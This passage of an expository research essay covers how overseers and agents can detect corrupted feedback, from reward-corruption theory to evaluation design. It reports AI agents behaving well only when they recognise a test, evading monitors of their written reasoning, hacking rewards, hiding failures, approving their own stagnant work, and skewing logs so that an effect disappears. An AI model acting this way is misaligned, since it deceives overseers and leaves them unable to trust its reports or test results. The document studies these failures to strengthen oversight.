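An agent may behave well in a test because it knows it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). According to these highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

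OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the evaluation group Apollo found high rates of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra and said of its own results that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" either way, as Transformer reported. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

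Suppose an agent hacks a fraction h of the time in ordinary work, and recognises a fraction a of tests and behaves well in those. If the tests otherwise resemble its work, then

hack rate in tests = h × (1 − a)

The test measures only the product of h, the model's hacking rate in ordinary work, and the share of tests it fails to recognise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the safety company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A rate of 0.8% fits a model that hacks 0.8% of the time everywhere, but it also fits one that hacks 8% of the time in ordinary work, recognises nine tests in ten, and doesn't hack in those. If the model recognises every test, the result gives no information about h.

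A high rate of exploitation is more informative than a low one, because it shows that the agent can find the exploit and will use it in at least some circumstances. Even so, the agent may have taken an artificial game as an invitation to find a trick. A low rate is good evidence only if the overseer has separate reasons to believe the agent did not recognise the test.

The agent's written reasoning can provide some evidence of whether it has noticed the test. The overseer could compare runs in which the agent mentions grading or monitoring with runs in which it does not. If the agent hacks less in the runs that mention them, awareness is probably suppressing the behaviour. If the rates are the same, the agent may still have noticed the test without mentioning it. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario *metagaming*, and warns that it may not stay visible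 in a model's written reasoning as training continues.

Some of the methods do not depend on fooling the agent. A causal influence diagram describes the design, so it requires no test of behaviour. Krueger and colleagues tested the training method, using learners far too simple to recognise an evaluation. Random nudges and outside surveys work on ordinary conversations, so the agent has no separate test to recognise.

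The overseer can also mix the impossible bookings from the previous section into ordinary work and compare how often the agent falsely confirms them there and in formal tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-confirmation rates of 0.8% and 8%, the overseer needs about 130 such requests in each setting. The agent is less likely to suspect a test when it sees an impossible booking than when it sees a file labelled "solution".

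## What the agent can find out for itself

The tests described so far depend on an overseer. An agent could also try to check its own signal, using information the overseer lacks, such as what it was trying to achieve. But what it can learn this way is limited, however long it observes.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out this limit for an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only

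observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

where C_s is a corruption function that may turn any true reward into any other. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. They judge an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the truth.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0 for baking cakes. Two different worlds would produce these readings:

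| | Sensor works | Sensor reverses everything |
|---|---|---|
| True reward for showering | 1 | 0 |
| True reward for baking | 0 | 1 |
| Observed reward for showering | 1 | 1 |
| Observed reward for baking | 0 | 0 |

If the robot spends a share p of 100 steps in the shower, it earns 100p in one world and 100(1 − p) in the other. The two add up to 100, so it misses at least 50 in one of the worlds. The worst policy misses 100. The *no-free-lunch theorem* extends this to any number of states. If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, but the corruption keeps the observed rewards the same.

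More showers and more cakes would not help the robot tell the two worlds apart, because both would keep giving the same readings. An agent can learn how its observed reward depends on its actions by varying them at random, but that relationship is the same in both worlds. They differ only in whether the observed reward is worth having.

An agent that tries to earn the true reward can also fail. Everitt and colleagues studied an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward. Even with only a few corrupt states and plentiful high rewards, in the worst case this agent did as badly as one that pursued observed reward. It settles on whichever observed reward best indicates a high true reward according to its prior beliefs, and a corrupt state may produce that observed reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, the agent could lose 0.9 in true reward per step, out of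 a possible 1.

When corruption is rarer, an agent can be less uncertain about its true average reward, but some uncertainty remains. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two worlds in which an adversary replaces a share ε of the rewards. The observed rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, but the true averages differ in proportion to √ε. Cutting the corrupted share to a quarter therefore only halves the difference.

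### Seeing one state from another

The theorem applies when the corruption could take any form, so an agent can do better if it knows something about the corruption in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. Everitt and colleagues call learning *decoupled* when the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone there whether standing in the shower had been useful.

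Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives false readings. From each state, the robot observes the rewards of both, and both times it reads 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These readings could be wrong only if both states gave false readings, so they are right. A robot that saw only the reward of its current state could not rule out that both true rewards were 0 or that both were 1.

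Two viewpoints are enough here only because they agree. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state that is certain to be safe or from more than 2q states. Here q is the maximum number of corrupt states, so the majority of more than 2q states is always right.

For the support agent, a safe state might be a review of its actions after the conversation ends, done by someone who never spoke to it. Asking more customers is less reliable, because if the agent has flattered ten of them, all ten may give the same wrong answer.

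An agent without such evidence can still limit the damage by *quantilising*, which means picking at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the one with the highest. It loses at most about 6% of the maximum true reward if 0.1% of states are corrupt, and at most 53% if 10% are. These figures assume that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses, which is seldom possible outside simple problems.

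### Discounting one's own actions

Animals face a related problem. When an animal moves its eyes, the image on the retina shifts even though the world has stayed still, and the receptors respond as they would to movement in the world. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, the nervous system tells the two kinds of shift apart with an internal copy of the motor command. An *efference copy* is a signal that cancels the predictable, self-caused part of a sensation. *Corollary discharge* is a broader term for any motor signal that influences how the brain processes sensation.

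A singing cricket's wings create air currents that stimulate the sensors it uses to detect predators. Singing males ignore these currents but still respond to other wind. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, recorded from crickets whose nervous systems were producing the singing pattern without creating any wind. Nerve cells in the escape pathway responded less to a puff of air during this activity, and in two of these cells the inhibition matched the rhythm of the singing pattern. Because the crickets were making no wind, the inhibition must have come from the motor command.

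The copy can also include a detailed prediction. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes experiments in which people repeatedly say "ah". Their auditory cortex responds less to their voice as they speak than to a recording of it played back later, but this reduction depends on hearing the voice undistorted. More than a dozen studies have found a weaker reduction in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of it, which may help explain why some of them attribute self-produced sensations to someone else.

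The support agent could subtract the expected effect of its pressing (bA) from the rating (S) to recover true satisfaction (V), since S − bA = V. In the week when satisfaction dropped by one unit, the rating fell by 0.67 and the agent pressed 0.67 units harder. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.67 from −0.67 gives −1, the true change. If it used 0.2 for b instead of 0.5, it would get −0.8. The agent therefore has to learn b, which it can't do from a record of how hard it pressed alone.

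Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, proposes a measure that shows why:

agency gain = prediction error without knowing the action − prediction error knowing it

In the two worlds that left identical logs, knowing how hard the agent pressed reduces the squared error of rating predictions by 10%. This is true even in the world where pressing does nothing, because the agent presses harder when ratings are low. Knowing only u, the part of the pressing that doesn't depend on ratings, reduces the error by 20% in the world where pressing works and not at all in the other. An agent should therefore log its random choices separately from its total action.

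Ye tested the measure on a tiny neural network that predicted four fluctuating signals, one of which its own actions altered. When Ye trained the network's policy directly to increase agency gain, the action became almost constant and the gain disappeared, because the network had nothing to compare. In another experiment, the network's internal state held little information about recent actions. A classifier given that state recognised only 12.3% of the moments just after the network had acted. When Ye gave the network a running average of its recent actions as an extra input, this rose to 56.5%. The results support keeping an explicit log, but only tentatively, because most of them come from a single random seed.

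Some language models can compare a text with what they had intended to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some could use this comparison to tell their own output from words researchers had inserted, though it calls the ability highly unreliable. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) altered the stored intention in Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model. The model then denied writing text it had written, or accepted inserted text as its own. This is the closest known parallel to an efference copy, and because the experiment changed the intention directly, it is stronger evidence than the model's answers alone.

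Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), however, argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that when a model seems to introspect, it may be responding to surface cues, and that behaviour alone cannot establish introspection. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out that models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether they detected a change. A transcript is a much better record of what an agent wrote than the agent's own report. Knowing that it wrote a note doesn't tell an agent whether the note is true. Chen and colleagues found that marking where notes came from helps only if the marks correlate with truth.

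### Judging feedback from the inside

An agent could also look for signs of bad feedback in its own learning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, call their design for this the *Monitor-Trust-Regulator* framework:

1. The monitor tracks how fast the policy is changing, whether it keeps preferring the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates.
2. The trust estimator uses these measurements to sort experiences into a stable and an unstable group. Each experience gets a weight between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable group.
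3. The regulator multiplies each learning update by this weight, so doubtful experiences count for less.

The weights change more slowly than the policy, so a single odd reward has little effect, and they can rise again if the feedback improves.

The researchers tested the design on a simulated running robot, replacing 30% of its rewards with random values. The average score rose from 805 to 854, and the worst from 383 to 634. But they ran each method only five times, with standard deviations of 137 and 103, so the difference in averages could easily be chance. They would need about 93 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. When the corruption occurred only in certain states, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914, with standard deviations of 182 and 158. Chance is very unlikely to explain that increase if the standard deviations describe variation between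 runs, but the paper is inconsistent about this and elsewhere describes such figures as variation over the last ten evaluations.

In both tests, the experimenters caused the corruption, not the agent. Random false rewards pull the policy in different directions, which the monitor can detect. A rating that rises every time the agent presses would push the policy in a consistent direction, so the monitor would probably give it a high weight. The house robot's readings are the same in both worlds, so the monitor would give them the same weight in each. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their method works against deception that adapts to it.

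They also trained a ten-class classifier, giving it wrong labels for two of the classes during the first 30% of training. It became more confident while learning the wrong answers and stayed confident afterwards, as its accuracy recovered to about 98%. Its uncertainty distinguished the misleading phase from the later one with a score of 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. Some of this difference may reflect the passage of time, because uncertainty usually falls during training even with correct labels.

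An agent could also experiment on its feedback. Su (2026), in *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements*, suggests that agents repeat actions, vary their strength and treat the changes that consistently follow as feedback. In a small simulation, an agent that could switch possible causes on and off needed an average of 2.95 queries to a language model to find the right one, compared with 5.29 for an agent that only watched (p = 0.02). This is reasonable evidence that intervening is faster than watching, but none of the feedback in the simulation was corrupted. Su's rule might even favour corrupted signals. The support agent would keep high ratings as good feedback because they consistently follow its pleading.

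### When agents grade their own progress

An agent that judges its own work can go wrong without any tampering. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to get more people to sign up. A simulator on a separate network, which the agent could not reach, calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the site, including page size and the number of steps. In each of six rounds, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator either accepted it or restored the previous version.

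The researchers compared three evaluators, with three runs of each. The site started with an average of 33 sign-ups. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them.

| Basis for accepting a change | Improvements accepted | Other changes accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
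| A stronger model's judgement | 63% | 40% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 100% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

In one run that relied on the agent's reports, the first three changes removed unnecessary steps and made the page clearer, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer testimonial, also sounded sensible but lowered sign-ups to 91.

The stronger model was instructed to be critical and read the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. It accepted five of eight improvements and four of ten harmful changes, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second task, success meant meeting a written specification, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same model made no mistakes on this task, while half the changes accepted on the agent's own word achieved nothing. This supports Park and Choi's view that the model lacked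 information rather than skill on the first task.

The external check rejected every useless change by definition, so the 0% in the table is not a finding. In a more informative variant, the agent learned only whether its change had been accepted, not the numbers. It ended with 110 sign-ups, close to the 113 with full feedback, which suggests that most of the benefit came from undoing bad changes. But this was a pilot with three runs per condition, and the researchers chose how strongly each property of the site affected sign-ups.

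The simulator also had no noise. Real ratings are noisy, so a rule that accepts any measured rise would accept a change with no effect half the time and reject a real improvement of one standard error 16% of the time.

An external measure can be flawed too. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose, so the simulator scored the change as an improvement. The stronger model had rejected the change because it would add unverified accounts, and that may have been the better judgement.

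Park and Choi began the study after observing an agent that had run a real website for six weeks. It approved all 57 of its evaluated work cycles because each produced some new analysis, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation but carried on, since analysing it also counted as progress. After the operators made approval depend on real results, checked by a separate program, the agent turned from analysis to releasing changes. This is a single case with no comparison, so other explanations are possible.

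### Reports and records

An agent that detects an inflated signal still has to report it, and it may be worse off for doing so. Suppose the support agent's training rewards high ratings, and the overseer would respond to a report by subtracting the half point that pressing adds. Training would then favour agents that say nothing, just as it led Williams and colleagues' booking agent to hide its failures. An agent that loses from the corruption, like the throttled scanner, has no such reason to keep quiet. Overseers should therefore expect more reports of corruption that hurts the agent than of corruption that helps it.

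An agent's report that a signal is corrupted can still be valuable. Suppose 20% of signals are corrupted, and agents report 30% of the corrupted signals and 2% of the sound ones. A report raises the probability that a signal is corrupted from 20% to 79%, while the absence of a report lowers it only to 15%. An overseer should investigate reports but not assume a signal is sound because the agent didn't report it.

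To check the agent's account, the overseer needs a record of:

- each action as the software carried it out, with the time and the version of the model and prompt
- each random choice, with the probabilities of the alternatives
- the effect that the agent predicted before it saw the result
- the signal that the agent read, along with the value at its source
- any notes that the agent retrieved from memory

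Recorded predictions let the overseer check how reliable the agent's claims are. Park and Choi also recommend append-only logs, so that an agent can't alter earlier entries to fit its current account. This advice comes from the website case, and they have not tested it separately.

Software outside the agent's control should write these records and also draw the random numbers. If the agent chooses the numbers itself, they may be related to satisfaction. Let c be the covariance between u and V. The instrumental estimate of the effect of pressing is then

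(b + c) / (1 − kc)

With b = 0.5 and k = 1, a covariance of −0.5 makes the estimate zero. So if an agent pressed harder when satisfaction was low and recorded the extra pressing as random, its log could make pressing seem to have no effect.
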